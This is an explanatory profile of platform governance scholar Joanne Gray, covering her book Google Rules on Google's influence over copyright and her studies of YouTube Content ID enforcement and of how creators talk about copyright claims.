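# Joanne Gray, platform governance scholar at the University of Sydney

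## Who is Joanne Gray, and how did she come to study platforms?

Joanne Gray is a lecturer in digital cultures at the University of Sydney. She studies how large technology companies, mainly Google and Meta, which owns Facebook, make and enforce rules for their users, and what governments can do about it. She publishes as Joanne E. Gray or Joanne Elizabeth Gray. Oxford University Press published *Google Rules*, her book on Google and copyright, in 2020. She has been editor-in-chief of the journal *Policy & Internet* since April 2025. She came to the subject through managing artists in the music business and a doctorate in legal studies.

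### Some background on platforms and copyright

Platform governance means the rules that online platforms set for their users, how they enforce them, and the laws that bind the platforms. In their guidance to contributors, the editors of Policy & Internet distinguish regulation from governance. Regulation means binding rules that governments or their delegates typically enforce, while governance includes all the structures, processes and norms through which people exercise authority and are held accountable for it. Much platform governance involves no government. When Facebook removes a post for breaking its hate speech standards, the company has written the rule, found the breach and chosen the penalty. Content moderation refers to such decisions, by people or software, to remove, restrict or leave up what users post. Private rule-making is the broader term for companies setting binding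 rules through contracts, policies and software, where one might expect a legislature or a court to set them.

Fair use is the doctrine in US law that permits some uses of copyrighted work without permission. Judges decide each case by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much of it was used, and how the use affects the market for it. In 2004, Google announced a project to scan millions of books, let people search the full text and show them snippets. When authors sued, the company argued that this was like a digital card catalogue and therefore fair use. The authors wanted $750 a book, as much as $2 billion in all, according to Managing IP's *Google is waging war on IP law*, an opinion piece published while the case was still open. A federal appeals court sided with Google in 2015. Australia, where Gray works, has only the narrower doctrine of fair dealing, which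 covers listed purposes such as criticism, parody and news reporting.

Notice and takedown is the procedure in the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) by which a platform removes material after a complaint from a rights holder, the person or company that owns the copyright. The complaint identifies the work and the offending copy. The platform takes the copy down and tells the user. If the user objects in a counter-notice, the platform restores the material after about two weeks unless the rights holder goes to court. A platform that follows the procedure avoids liability for what its users uploaded. This gives platforms an incentive to remove material even when a complaint is weak, since they can owe damages for ignoring a valid complaint but usually face little penalty for acting on a bad one.

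YouTube's Content ID system checks videos without waiting for a complaint. Rights holders supply files of their songs, films or broadcasts, and software compares every upload against them. When it finds a match, the rights holder can block the video, earn money from it or track it. Users can dispute a claim, but the dispute goes first to whoever made the claim. The software detects when two recordings are the same, but a match doesn't establish whether the second use was fair. Content ID is a standard example of private rule-making because YouTube designed it, rather than a parliament or court.

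### From artist management to a doctorate on Google

Gray worked in the Australian music industry for more than a decade. In 2010 she set up her own company and managed recording and performing artists in Australia and overseas, according to a biography on a Dutch bookseller's site, Wristers' *Joanne Elizabeth Gray*. The biography also lists a Bachelor of Commerce with first class honours in political economy, the study of how economic and political power shape each other, and a Master of International Law.

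In February 2020, Gray put online an extract from her book, also titled *Google Rules*, in which she described how her work in music led to her research. She recalled having long felt that something was wrong with copyright. She thought the policy debate gave too much attention to established industry players, and that its central concepts had little to do with how artists work. Then Google began arguing for changes to the law that would give the public more access to creative works. "Could Google be a corporate white knight?" she asked, or were Hollywood and Rupert Murdoch right to call it a parasite? She concluded that neither picture was accurate. She was introducing her own book and probably tidied the story in hindsight, but it does explain why her research does not assume that what is good for rights holders is good for artists, or that a company is on the public's side because it opposes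 the rights holders.

Gray has a PhD in legal studies from Australian Catholic University, according to *Dr Joanne Gray*, her former staff page at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane. The degree is easy to misattribute because much of her early published work lists QUT as her affiliation. Australian Catholic University's repository holds her thesis, *Google rules*, dated February 2018. Gray presented it as the first comprehensive documentation of Google's influence on copyright, with evidence from several jurisdictions and years.

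While working on it, she spent time in 2016 as a visiting researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. According to her author profile at *Internet Policy Review*, the visit gave her insights into Silicon Valley culture that went into the book. *Governed by Google*, a 2017 conference paper, asks whether private companies that negotiate and enforce copyright rules across large parts of the internet have a responsibility to act in the public interest. The same question runs through her later work.

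### Queensland, then Sydney

After her doctorate, Gray completed a postdoctoral fellowship in 2019 with Nicolas Suzor, a legal scholar at QUT who works on platform governance. By the time the book came out she was a lecturer at QUT, and she became a chief investigator at its Digital Media Research Centre. She taught copyright and internet law as well as subjects such as Global Entertainment and Creative Enterprise. With the copyright scholar Cheryl Foong she wrote a law journal article, *From Little Things Big Things Grow* (2020), on the Australian scheme that lets courts order internet providers and search engines to block foreign piracy sites. Under that scheme rights holders and providers can agree to extend a block to mirror sites without going back to a judge, and Foong and Gray criticised its lack of transparency. Gray also published a study of automated copyright enforcement on YouTube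 that year.

She moved to Sydney in 2022. Sydney University Press' *MECO timeline*, a chronology of the university's media and communications department, lists her among that year's new staff. The other evidence fits that date. QUT's research centre lists her 2021 article on TikTok among its publications, and her first role at the Sydney-based *Policy & Internet* dates from 2022. Her field at Sydney, Digital Cultures, was once a small cross-disciplinary program with its own research profile. According to Sydney University Press, it had 2.6 staff in 2013, while the media department had more than fifteen.

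Lecturer is the best-supported answer for Gray's current rank. It is equivalent to an American assistant professor, according to a University of Queensland job advertisement. Her undated university biography (Sydney Business Insights' *Joanne Gray*) and a conference paper from late 2025 both list her as a lecturer. But the biography in the paper also lists a journal post she had given up by April of that year, so the text was probably old. Biographies of her co-author Ben Egliston also differ. The Portobello Bookshop's page for a book she wrote with two Sydney colleagues lists him as a lecturer, while Pearls and Irritations' *Ben Egliston* (2025) lists him as a senior lecturer. A later promotion for Gray would not be surprising.

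### The journal and the research centre

*Policy & Internet* began at the University of Oxford in 2009 and moved to Sydney in 2021 under Jonathon Hutchinson, an associate professor there. Gray became commissioning editor in 2022. In April 2025 Policy & Internet (2025) announced that she would replace Hutchinson as editor-in-chief and that he would stay on the editorial team. The journal's impact factor, a rough measure of how often other researchers cite its recent articles, had risen from 1.9 in 2019 to 4.1 in 2024. Several profiles still call Gray commissioning editor, the role she held from 2022 to early 2025.

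The editors want work that informs policy and matters beyond a single country. They ask for evidence and discourage argumentative essays. Readers can fairly apply the same standard to Gray's own publications. The job also includes the journal's biennial conference. The October 2025 call for papers, which the European regional editor Nadia Tjahja circulated as *CfP for 2026 Policy & Internet Conference*, directed proposals to Gray for a meeting in Sydney from 30 September to 2 October 2026.

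Gray is also affiliated with the Australian Research Council (ARC) Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, or ADM+S. The ARC is a government funding body, and automated decision-making is the use of software to make, or largely make, decisions that affect people. RMIT University in Melbourne hosts the centre, which opened in 2020 and includes eight other Australian universities, among them QUT and Sydney. Its researchers come from law, the social sciences and computer science, and they work on automated decisions in health, social services, transport and the news media. The centre also trains students and develops policy for governments, companies and non-profits. Its funding ends in 2026 according to its membership policy, or in 2027 according to UNSW Sydney, one of the nine universities.

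ADM+S's *Dr Joanne Gray* describes her as an affiliate of the centre. Under the membership policy, ADM+S (2025), chief investigators are senior researchers at the participating universities who take intellectual responsibility for the centre's research and supervise its staff. Partner investigators have a comparable role at partner organisations, and associate investigators work on particular projects with specific deliverables. Affiliates are associated with the centre but don't have to do research for it and cannot receive its funding, although one of the universities may support a collaborative visit. An existing chief or partner investigator must nominate each affiliate, and the centre's executive committee decides whether to accept them. Gray's affiliation therefore doesn't make ADM+S's output hers or mean that the centre commissioned her work. This matters a little more than usual in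 her case because Google Australia is one of the centre's industry partners, and Google is the company she has written about most. She is a chief investigator at the International Digital Policy Observatory, and was previously one at QUT's research centre.

### The people she works with

Gray often publishes with co-authors, who fall roughly into a Brisbane group and a Sydney group. Suzor, her postdoctoral mentor, worked with her on the YouTube study. D. Bondy Valdovinos Kaye, a media and communication researcher she knew at QUT, later co-authored research with her on how YouTube and Facebook users understand and get around the rules.

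In Sydney she has worked on digital policy with Terry Flew, who also came from QUT, joining the university in 2021. The Policymaker's *Terry Flew* lists him as professor of digital communication and culture and co-director of the Centre for Artificial Intelligence, Trust and Governance. Her co-authors on the book *Governing Social Virtual Reality* are Marcus Carter, a professor of human-computer interaction (the study of how people use and experience computers), and Egliston, who works in digital cultures and holds an ARC fellowship on regulating digital games. Carter and Egliston had worked together before Gray arrived. The University of Sydney (2021) dates their research on the ethics of virtual reality to 2019, and Egliston was still at QUT in 2021.

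A workshop on online safety took her further from media studies. Gray was one of seven organisers, led by Senuri Wijenayake, a computing researcher at RMIT. The others worked on cybersecurity, youth mental health and the safety of older people online. Their proposal, *Advancing Interdisciplinary Approaches to Online Safety Research* (2025), scheduled the workshop for 30 November 2025 at the Australian human-computer interaction conference in Sydney. They argued that researchers on online harm work in separate groups, which could lead to design solutions that fail to meet users' varied needs and policies that overlook serious usability problems. To show the scale of the problem, they cited a survey by the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, in which 70% of adults had had at least one negative experience online in the year to November 2022. That figure covers experiences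 from hate speech to financial scams, so it is a better guide to how common bad experiences are than to how serious they are.

The organisers planned for 15 to 20 participants and invited policymakers, companies and community advocates as well as academics. Mixed groups of four or five would compare their research in the morning, draft a joint project after lunch, and then take questions and criticism from the room. A panel of experts would close the day. The organisers intended to send the draft projects to everyone who came and post them online, hoping some of the groups would continue.

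## What does Google Rules say about Google's power over copyright?

In court and before governments, Google argued for more freedom to use copyrighted work without permission. On its own services, it made private deals with large rights holders and used software to enforce the resulting rules. Because of this conduct, Gray rejected descriptions of the company as either a defender of public access to culture or a parasite on the creative industries.

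Google looks most like a defender of the public when compared with the companies that shaped copyright policy before it. In 1995 a US government working group, some of whose staff had professional ties to the entertainment industry, proposed treating every digital transmission as the distribution of a copy, counting temporary copies in a computer's memory as reproductions, and banning tools for getting around digital locks. Congress enacted a version of that ban in the DMCA in 1998. Google, whose search engine cannot work without copying web pages, argued for broader exceptions to copyright. Gray credits the company with widening a debate that media companies had dominated.

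Gray objects to Google's main reason for defending copyright exceptions, which was that they encourage innovation. She classes this as a neoliberal argument, meaning one based on trust in markets and a belief that governments should do less. The entertainment industry's claim that creators need strong property rights as an incentive rests on similar economics. She thinks culture, like health care and education, is badly suited to free markets, so a policy debate between these two camps leaves out much of what the public needs from copyright. This is a political judgement, and a reader with more faith in markets could reject it while accepting all her evidence about Google.

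A simpler problem with the charge that Google is a parasite is that its services also make money for rights holders. Gray lists that revenue among the benefits of Content ID, YouTube's matching system, but she worries about who writes the rules that govern the payments.

### From the thesis to the book

The book grew out of Gray's doctorate, and the German National Library catalogues it as a thesis publication. The abstracts of the two works differ in emphasis. In the thesis, Gray documented the political, legal and private means by which Google pursued its copyright aims, and ended with ways to make digital copyright serve a broad range of people. In the book, she opens with the harm that industry lobbying does to the public interest and gives much more attention to private rule-making and automated enforcement. She also calls the regulation of Google "one of the most pressing policy questions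 of our time". In the extract she put online, she describes the closing chapters as proposals for confronting the company's economic, political and social power.

So the aim seems to have moved from repairing copyright towards restraining Google. But the change is easy to exaggerate, because both abstracts contain almost the same sentence about a new generation of monopolistic companies.

### Google in court

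Gray sums up Google's policy in a chapter title, "Innovate First, Permission Later". The company builds a service, copies what the service needs, and lets copyright owners object afterwards. Copyright normally requires anyone who wants to copy a work to ask first.

*Field v. Google* (2006) is a clear example. Blake Field, a lawyer and writer in Nevada, sued Google for offering searchers stored copies of his web pages. Google's software copies the pages it finds unless the owner adds a short instruction not to. Field knew about the instruction and left it out. The court ruled for Google, partly because it took his silence as permission and partly because it considered the copies fair use. The following year a federal appeals court took a similar view of the thumbnail pictures in Google's image search. This arrangement works for a search engine, which couldn't ask the owner of every page on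 the web for permission, but it puts the burden on owners to know that they can opt out and how.

The fight over Google Books tested the same policy on a much larger scale. It ended in April 2016, when the US Supreme Court declined to hear the authors' appeal. *The Foxfire of Fair Use* (Rimmer, 2017) calls Google's win an important milestone for copyright law. *Second Circuit clears the last hurdle for Google Book Search*, by the copyright scholar Matthew Sag, calls it a great victory for the public interest. Sag was not neutral, as he had helped write a brief in the case for researchers who analyse large collections of text, but those researchers did gain from the ruling. His verdict is a useful check on Gray's suspicion of corporate litigation, because other people can use a right that a company won for its own reasons. They may not benefit equally, since the ruling applies to anyone who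 wants to scan books but few organisations can afford to scan millions of them. That imbalance fits the title of a later chapter by Gray, "From Access to Monopoly".

Google won again in April 2021, after *Google Rules* came out. The Supreme Court held in *Google v. Oracle* that the company had made fair use of about 11,500 lines of code from the Java programming platform when it built its Android phone software. Google had copied the code without a licence and defended the copying for more than a decade.

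The policy did much worse in Europe. Belgian newspapers sued Google over the headlines and fragments of articles displayed on Google News, to which Gray devotes a chapter. Google replied that the fragments were too small to protect, that it was reporting the news, and that publishers who had done nothing to stop its software had implicitly agreed, an argument that had worked in Nevada. According to the law firm KWM's *Google makes the news by infringing the copyright in news articles*, the publishers won both at trial and on appeal, and the Brussels courts rejected all of these arguments.

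European legislators then strengthened the publishers' position. Article 15 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive gave publishers a right over the online use of their articles, and the French competition authority ordered Google to negotiate payment under it, according to *digital single market*, a page of updates from the law firm Latham & Watkins. The authority later fined Google €500 million in 2021 and €250 million in 2024 over how it handled those negotiations. Google's *Contribution to the Commission's Call for Evidence on a Targeted Initiative* (2026), a submission to the European Commission, reports agreements covering more than 5,500 news publications in 25 EU countries. Governments can evidently change Google's behaviour when they have a specific law and a regulator willing to use it. That supports Gray's case for regulation but also limits any claim that Google gets its way everywhere.

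### Lobbying for fair use in Australia

In 2013 the Australian Law Reform Commission proposed replacing the country's closed list of copyright exceptions with American-style fair use. Gray's research draws on Google's submission to the commission, which shows how the company argued for its policy outside court. Google explained that under the existing law, a court could consider whether a use was fair only if it had one of the listed purposes. The company claimed that running a search engine in Australia therefore carried an unacceptable legal risk, because crawling and indexing the web involve copying that no listed exception clearly covered.

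Google also wanted to change the commission's suggested example of a use that might be fair from "private and domestic" to "private or domestic", so that people could rely on it away from home. It asked for a note in the legislation making clear that technical copies would not become unfair merely because somebody later offered a licence for them. The note mattered commercially because courts weighing fair use consider the effect on the owner's market, and an owner can point to lost fees once a licence is on sale.

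Critics of fair use say it is too unpredictable. Google answered that American companies, from film studios to internet firms, make fair use decisions every day, and that anyone in doubt could consult more than 1,500 published opinions from around the world. This answer works better for Google than for a musician or documentary maker without a legal department, because a large company can treat a lawsuit as a cost of doing business. Google also pointed to codes of practice for documentary makers, which major American insurers had accepted, so the problem is at least partly solved.

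Rights holders believed that Google was also exerting influence less openly. Copyright Agency's *A quick update on copyright* relays an article alleging that groups behind a pro-fair-use campaign on Wikipedia had links to interests including Google. The article's author sat on the board of Copyright Agency, which had its own reasons to oppose fair use because it collects licence fees for writers and publishers. Even if the links existed, they would not show that Google ran the campaign. The same update reports that the Campaign for Accountability, an American watchdog group, found that Google had funded 329 policy papers in the United States and Europe since 2005. The group's research on Google received funding from Oracle, which was suing Google at the time. Even if the count is right, it shows that Google spent money on shaping the debate, but not how many of the papers would have reached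 different conclusions without that money.

Google argued openly and at length for fair use in Australia and persuaded the commission, which recommended it in its final report, but Australian governments have not enacted it. The music industry newsletter Complete Music Update (2026) reported in June that creative industries had seemed to have the advantage in resisting new exceptions in Australia and the UK, but feared a renewed push from technology companies.

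### Private rules on YouTube

Google changed the rules on YouTube without legislation. In *Governed by Google*, the slides she presented at a Texas A&M University roundtable in October 2017, Gray quotes a YouTube help page about its contracts with music companies. Some of these companies allow their recordings on YouTube only if YouTube handles videos containing them differently from other videos. As a result, the person who posted the video sometimes cannot appeal a Content ID claim or send a counter-notice.

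Suppose a critic uploads a review containing ten seconds of a song, and the review is fair use. If a private contract has removed the ways to object, the video can stay down without anyone considering whether the use was fair. The critic still has the legal exception but can't use it on the site where most of the audience is. This is hard to reconcile with Google's Australian submission, in which the company broadly supported stopping contracts from overriding exceptions for purposes such as criticism, parody and quotation.

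In *Governed by Google*, Gray argues that the damage builds up. Private negotiation puts the interests of the negotiating companies ahead of the public's and makes the rules harder to see and challenge. Turning the rules into software hides them further, and the software then enforces the outcome of that bargaining on people who had no part in it. The slides were not peer reviewed, and one help page can't show how often YouTube closed off appeals.

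The best independent support comes from *Privatizing Copyright* (2023) by Xiyin Tang, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who was previously Facebook's lead lawyer for music licensing. She pieced together the content of confidential licences from court filings, news reports and leaked documents, and concluded that YouTube and Facebook rarely rely on the notice-and-takedown law for this material, which private agreements govern instead. Some of these agreements remove fair use, and some also give owners a kind of moral right, a power to object to how others treat a work, which US law largely reserves for fine art. Tang goes further than Gray's slides on what the contracts contain, but her most revealing document is a leaked Facebook agreement, so her evidence about Google's terms is less direct.

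### What Google might owe the public

Gray asks whether such companies must act in the public interest, and Tang's work suggests one reason to answer yes. A contract normally binds only the parties who signed it, but these contracts control what millions of other people can post, and confidentiality clauses prevent those people from reading the terms.

The obvious reply is that nobody has a right to a YouTube account, and that music companies might refuse to license their songs at all without the special terms. Gray acknowledges that Content ID makes more material available and lowers the legal risk for users. Sag similarly writes in *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law* that automated enforcement may make platforms more hospitable to some kinds of content, though it may also burden fair use. The reply is weaker if video makers have no alternative to YouTube. The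 Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, argues that they largely depend on YouTube, so its choices set the norms for the whole industry.

Gray's own answer takes the form of four preliminary guidelines for companies that enforce copyright with software.

The system should account for copyright exceptions, but this is the hardest requirement to carry out because matching software cannot reliably judge why someone used a recording. Filters still often fail to account for exceptions, according to *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026). In *Algorithmic Fair Use*, the legal scholar Dan Burk warns that even if software could apply these exceptions, people might get used to whatever version of fair use the programmers had built, until the software's biases changed the legal standard itself. Having software flag possible fair uses for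 a person to decide could meet part of his objection.

Companies should publish the copyright rules that govern their platforms, including rules they negotiated privately or built into software. Google would likely object that these rules are commercially sensitive, as its 2026 submission argues about its artificial intelligence licensing deals with rights holders. Commercial sensitivity is a fair reason to keep prices secret, but a much weaker reason to hide from users a rule that decides whether their videos stay up.

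One of the four proposals is that anyone whose material a company removes should receive a notice explaining their legal recourse, including a counter-notice process that no private agreement or software can bypass. This proposal addresses the YouTube contracts most directly, and it would also cost Google the most if music companies insisted on the old terms.

Companies should record every enforcement action and make the data public. YouTube has published regular copyright transparency reports since 2021, with totals for claims and disputes. These totals help, but outside researchers can't use them to check whether a particular removal was right.

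The guidelines have no enforcement mechanism, so a company could adopt the easy ones and ignore the rest. The EU has since turned parts of them into law. Article 17 of the 2019 directive protects quotation, criticism and parody on large video and music platforms and requires a complaints process with human review. The Digital Services Act of 2022 requires platforms to explain removals to users. Tang objects that Article 17 also pushes platforms into private licensing and filtering, which would entrench the system Gray criticises. Chann (2025), in *Application, Enforcement and Balance of UK Copyright Law in the Digital World*, accepts that regulation has shifted towards private arrangements and favours working with them. Gray's guidelines are closer to that position than her language about corporate power might suggest, since they would keep the private system but make it accountable to the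 public.

### Google's defence, and the argument over AI

In the 2026 submission, Google presents itself as a long-standing partner of the creative industries. It says YouTube paid creators, artists and media companies $100 billion between 2021 and 2024, and that Content ID has generated billions of dollars for content creators. These large sums count against the view of Google as a parasite, but they don't resolve Gray's main complaint, because a system can pay rights holders well and still treat a critic or parodist unfairly.

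The submission also shows that Google's basic position has changed little. EU law lets companies copy material for data analysis, including AI training, unless the owner has opted out, and Google wants to keep that arrangement because asking every owner first would cost too much. This argument applies the reasoning of the Field case to AI. Google (2025) told the UK government that it was "no coincidence" that AI innovation had taken root in countries with fair use or similar exceptions. The correlation may be real, but the United States differs from most countries in many other ways, including having far more investment capital. Google also commissioned a report from the consultancy Oxford Economics on the economic importance of flexible copyright for AI training in the Asia-Pacific region.

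Independent musicians are suing Google for training AI on their music, in a case that involves both the public and private sides of the policy. The case may eventually depend on fair use, but Complete Music Update reported in June 2026 that Google was first trying to have it dismissed, arguing that the musicians had given permission when they uploaded their videos to YouTube.

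## What did her studies of YouTube and Facebook find?

*Google Rules* drew mostly on documents, such as court rulings, lobbying submissions and YouTube's help pages. These show what the rules are, but not how often a company applies them or what its users think of them. Gray and her co-authors looked for evidence of both in three later studies. On YouTube, they found that what happened to a video depended heavily on who owned the material in it, and that most people who spoke publicly about copyright enforcement thought it unfair. On Facebook, they found users who made light of getting around rules meant to prevent harm.

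### Following millions of videos

In *Playing with machines* (2020), Gray and Suzor tried to measure how often videos disappear from YouTube and why. At the time, YouTube had published very little about Content ID. They started from a random sample of 76.7 million videos collected in 2016 and 2017.

Gray and Suzor describe their method most fully in a conference paper from the previous year, *Algorithmic copyright enforcement on YouTube* (2019). The sample was then 59 million videos, and some details may have changed before the journal article came out.

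Every ten seconds, the researchers' software requested 50 videos from YouTube's search interface, all published during a ten-second window one minute earlier. Two weeks after each video was published, the software returned to its page to check whether it was still there. If it was gone, the software logged the reason given in the notice on the page. For example, if a record company had blocked a teenager's recording of a racing game over a pop song in the background, the software logged a Content ID block and, if the notice named the claimant, the claimant's name. Other logged reasons included the user deleting the video or YouTube closing the user's account.

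The researchers then had to find out what kind of video each one was. To get an idea of what YouTube was blocking, they ran a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, on the titles and descriptions of 20,000 videos. They picked a few kinds of video that people were already arguing over rather than trying to sort everything on the site. The final article covers full films, sport, gameplay and "hacks", meaning tutorials on getting around copy protection.

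They labelled about 5,000 videos by hand and used them to train a classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and trained on Wikipedia and books. They then improved the classifier through several rounds of active learning, labelling the further examples that should help it most and retraining it each time. The classifier would probably label the teenager's video as gameplay if it had a title like "Let's play, part 4" and a description naming the racing game. The video would then count as gameplay lost to a Content ID block, though nobody on the research team had watched it.

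By the time of the conference paper, the classifier was right on more than 93% of test videos. The researchers also checked its results by hand. In the final study, they used it to select roughly 13 million videos for closer analysis.

In the conference paper, Gray and Suzor counted 508,406 videos that were unavailable because of a copyright claim, including about 80,000 blocked in the country where their server was. They reported this as 1.2% of the sample, but it is 0.86% of 59 million. The percentage may come from an earlier or smaller count, since 508,406 is 1.2% of about 42 million. The 2020 article uses a larger sample and is the better source to cite.

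### Which videos disappeared, and who removed them

Videos were most often removed by users themselves, followed by account terminations, which take down everything on a channel, and then Content ID blocks. DMCA takedowns were the least common. This is good evidence for one of Gray's main claims about Google, that YouTube enforces copyright more through Content ID, a system it designed, than through the takedown procedure Congress wrote.

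Copyright may also have caused some of the other removals. YouTube can close an account after three copyright strikes, and people sometimes delete a video to get rid of a claim. Both would appear in the data under other labels, so copyright could have caused a larger share of removals than the share labelled as copyright.

Gray and Suzor found that YouTube videos associated with film piracy had very high removal rates, as well as the highest rates of account termination and of removal for breaking YouTube's terms of service. Removal rates were also very high for sport, including both highlights and live streams, and both copyright owners and YouTube seemed to be highly active in policing it. Videos of hacks were often removed too, but mostly for breaching the terms of service, which suggests that YouTube was policing them more than rights holders were.

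Gameplay videos were the exception, as few of them disappeared. When one did, the claim usually came from a music company, as with the imaginary racing game. Game publishers seemed largely to leave players alone, although a recording of a game may well infringe the publisher's copyright. The usual explanation is that such videos are free advertising.

The low removal rate for gameplay has other possible explanations. Matching software may detect films more easily than games, because pirated copies of a film contain the same pictures while every player produces different footage. Publishers rarely had gameplay taken down, but they didn't necessarily tolerate it for nothing, since a publisher can leave a video up and take its advertising revenue. A count of removals would not include those videos.

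Gray and Suzor concluded that people still make many of the important decisions in this heavily automated system. Because rights holders choose what happens to a match, a film studio and a game publisher can use the same tool with opposite results. Gray and Suzor welcomed this discretion, and added that it matters who uses it and why. A player whose channel depends on a publisher's goodwill has no obvious protection if the publisher changes its mind.

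### What the removal data can't show

The classifier analysed the videos' titles and descriptions, but not the videos themselves. A video labelled as a full film could be a pirated copy, a film old enough to be out of copyright, or a short clip advertising another website. Some of the terms-of-service removals in the film category may have been spam of the last kind, but the text alone isn't enough to confirm this.

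A removal rate also doesn't show whether the removals were lawful. If YouTube removes nine out of ten videos in a category, all nine may have infringed copyright, or several may have been criticism with a good fair use defence. To find out, someone would have to watch each video and make a legal judgement, which is hardly possible for 13 million of them.

The timing of the procedure in the conference paper would make the measured rates too low. A video that Content ID caught before publication or in the first minute afterwards would probably never have entered the sample, and one that came down in the third week would have counted as still available. The sample was also only as random as the results YouTube's search interface returned.

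The biggest gap is that Gray and Suzor measured the harshest results of enforcement, while most Content ID claims leave the video up and give the income to someone else. Rights holders chose to earn money from the video in over 90% of claims in 2025, according to *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, a report by TorrentFreak, a news site that covers copyright and piracy.

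Their finding on films also needs updating. In 2025, the advertising research firm Adalytics found thousands of pirated films and programmes on YouTube, with over 250 million views in total, according to TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows*. More than 200,000 people had watched a copy of Disney's new *Lilo & Stitch*. YouTube replied that Content ID had flagged 2.2 billion potentially infringing videos in a year. Both can be true, because a site that large can remove most pirated films and still have thousands left.

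### What video makers believed

Kaye and Gray (2021), in *Copyright Gossip*, studied how YouTube creators experience copyright enforcement, which the removal data don't show. They watched videos in which professional and aspiring creators talked about copyright. The title adapts an idea from research on beauty vloggers, who share informal knowledge about how YouTube's recommendations work. Such gossip can be wrong, but it is often the best information available to people whom companies tell little and lawmakers seldom consult.

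At the end of 2019, the researchers collected 213 videos by searching for terms such as "copyright strike" and "DMCA". They kept 144, all in English, posted between 2017 and 2019, and not made by institutions. The channels ranged from fewer than 1,000 subscribers to more than five million. Both researchers coded the same 20 videos to test their agreement, and one coded the other 124. Their agreement score was 0.69, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is respectable, but one person's judgement could still have affected the counts.

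Of the 83 videos that expressed a feeling about YouTube's copyright enforcement, 75 were negative. Only 29 expressed a feeling about copyright law in general, 15 positive and 14 negative. So the creators objected to how YouTube and rights holders applied copyright law much more than to the law itself. Their most common complaint was about false claims, which came up in 57 videos.

Much of the anger came from the dispute procedure, which one creator compared to "a murderer going to court and deciding whether he is guilty or not". In 2021 the claimant had up to 30 days to rule on a dispute and also ruled on the first appeal. The claimant could also answer with a formal takedown request, which put a strike on the creator's account. YouTube stepped in only when the creator filed a counter-notice.

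The music producer TheFatRat posted his own song on his channel, and another channel then made a copyright claim on it. He couldn't find any way to contact the claimant. His video about the dispute had seven million views by June 2021. Another creator said a small channel had demanded a $50 gift card to release a claim, a practice Kaye and Gray call copyright extortion.

Creators also had theories about how the system worked. The most common was that enforcement varies with the type of material. Creators mentioned music as heavily enforced 59 times, compared with 23 for video games. This fits the removal data, including the gameplay videos removed because of a song. Other theories were less well supported. Some creators believed that Content ID ignored clips shorter than 20 seconds, but others said that much shorter ones had triggered it. One man received a claim after saying the words "Bohemian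 Rhapsody" without playing any of the song, and he concluded that the people who file claims manually don't always watch the videos.

They mostly gave cautious advice on reducing the risk, such as getting permission, consulting a lawyer, writing politely to the claimant, or cutting the disputed part whether or not the claim had merit. A few gave up advertising income and relied on merchandise or donations. Eight videos recommended disguising copyrighted material, which one creator defended as civil disobedience. Permission did not always prevent a claim. One creator had an independent musician's consent to use a song, but a record label claimed the video because the song contained a sample.

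Kaye and Gray argue that a system biased towards over-enforcement changes what people are willing to make. They ask lawmakers to consider the harm that both automated and discretionary enforcement can do, and warn that the EU's new copyright rules might lead to more abusive claims. Their evidence for self-censorship is fairly direct, because creators describe what they cut and why, but their evidence for abuse is weaker because it doesn't include the claimants' side. People who post videos about copyright strikes are also more likely than other creators to have had a bad experience, so 75 out of 83 is not a reliable estimate of opinion across YouTube.

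### Comparing the complaints with YouTube's figures

YouTube's transparency reports confirm one part of the creators' gossip, that the most powerful copyright tool, Content ID, is limited to a small group. According to TorrentFreak, Content ID handled just over 2.5 billion claims in 2025, 14% more than the year before. Only 4,454 rights holders used it, yet they accounted for 99.48% of all copyright actions on the site. The ordinary web form for removal requests had 295,531 users.

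In 24 of the videos that Kaye and Gray studied, creators said there was no point in disputing a claim. They seem to have been too pessimistic. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million claims in 2025, about 0.5% of the total, and won 67% of those disputes, or more than 8.6 million. In 2024, uploaders usually won because the claimant released the claim or failed to answer in time, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*, so many evidently win without anyone deciding whether they were right.

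The low dispute rate is hard to interpret because YouTube has no count of the wrong claims that people leave undisputed. Rights holders could reasonably take the rate as a sign that nearly all their claims are correct, and many surely are, because the software matches identical recordings. But someone who fears a strike, or believes the claimant will reject a dispute, may accept a wrong claim.

YouTube's figures do support the creators' particular dislike of claims people file by hand. In the second half of 2023, uploaders disputed 0.97% of manual Content ID claims and 0.42% of automated ones, according to Google's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*. Manual claims were less than 0.5% of the total, and they tend to cover material the software missed, such as very brief clips, where disagreement is more likely anyway. Abuse of the web form is a more serious problem. YouTube's reviewers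 judged more than 6% of removal requests sent through it in 2025 to be probable false claims of ownership, and the rate of attempted abuse was over ten times higher than for the other tools.

Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein (2024), in *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance*, found much the same grievances as *Copyright Gossip* in 135 complaint videos from 2019 to 2023. False claims came up in 115 of them, and creators criticised manual claims about twice as often as automated ones. Only 11 videos blamed the law. The findings support *Copyright Gossip*, but the researchers were likely to find similar grievances because they adapted some of its categories and included only videos with complaints.

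They also noticed that creators complain about each other as well as about YouTube and the record companies, and that creators have their own unwritten rules. The earlier study had mostly passed over this. One rule is that you don't use copyright tools to claim a reaction or commentary video that contains clips of your work. Hallinan and colleagues see public shaming as a way to enforce such rules between equals, and to get a large company's attention when the official appeal fails. Shaming works better for people with big audiences. Almost none of the creators proposed leaving YouTube.

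Some of these problems remained in October 2026, when a company that fills YouTube with AI-generated videos claimed the musician Samantha Shokin's recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song, which nobody owns. YouTube took the video down, gave her a strike and rejected both of her appeals. The company dropped the claim within minutes of an email from the news site 404 Media, according to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026). One case can't show how common such mistakes are, but this one closely resembles what TheFatRat described eight years earlier.

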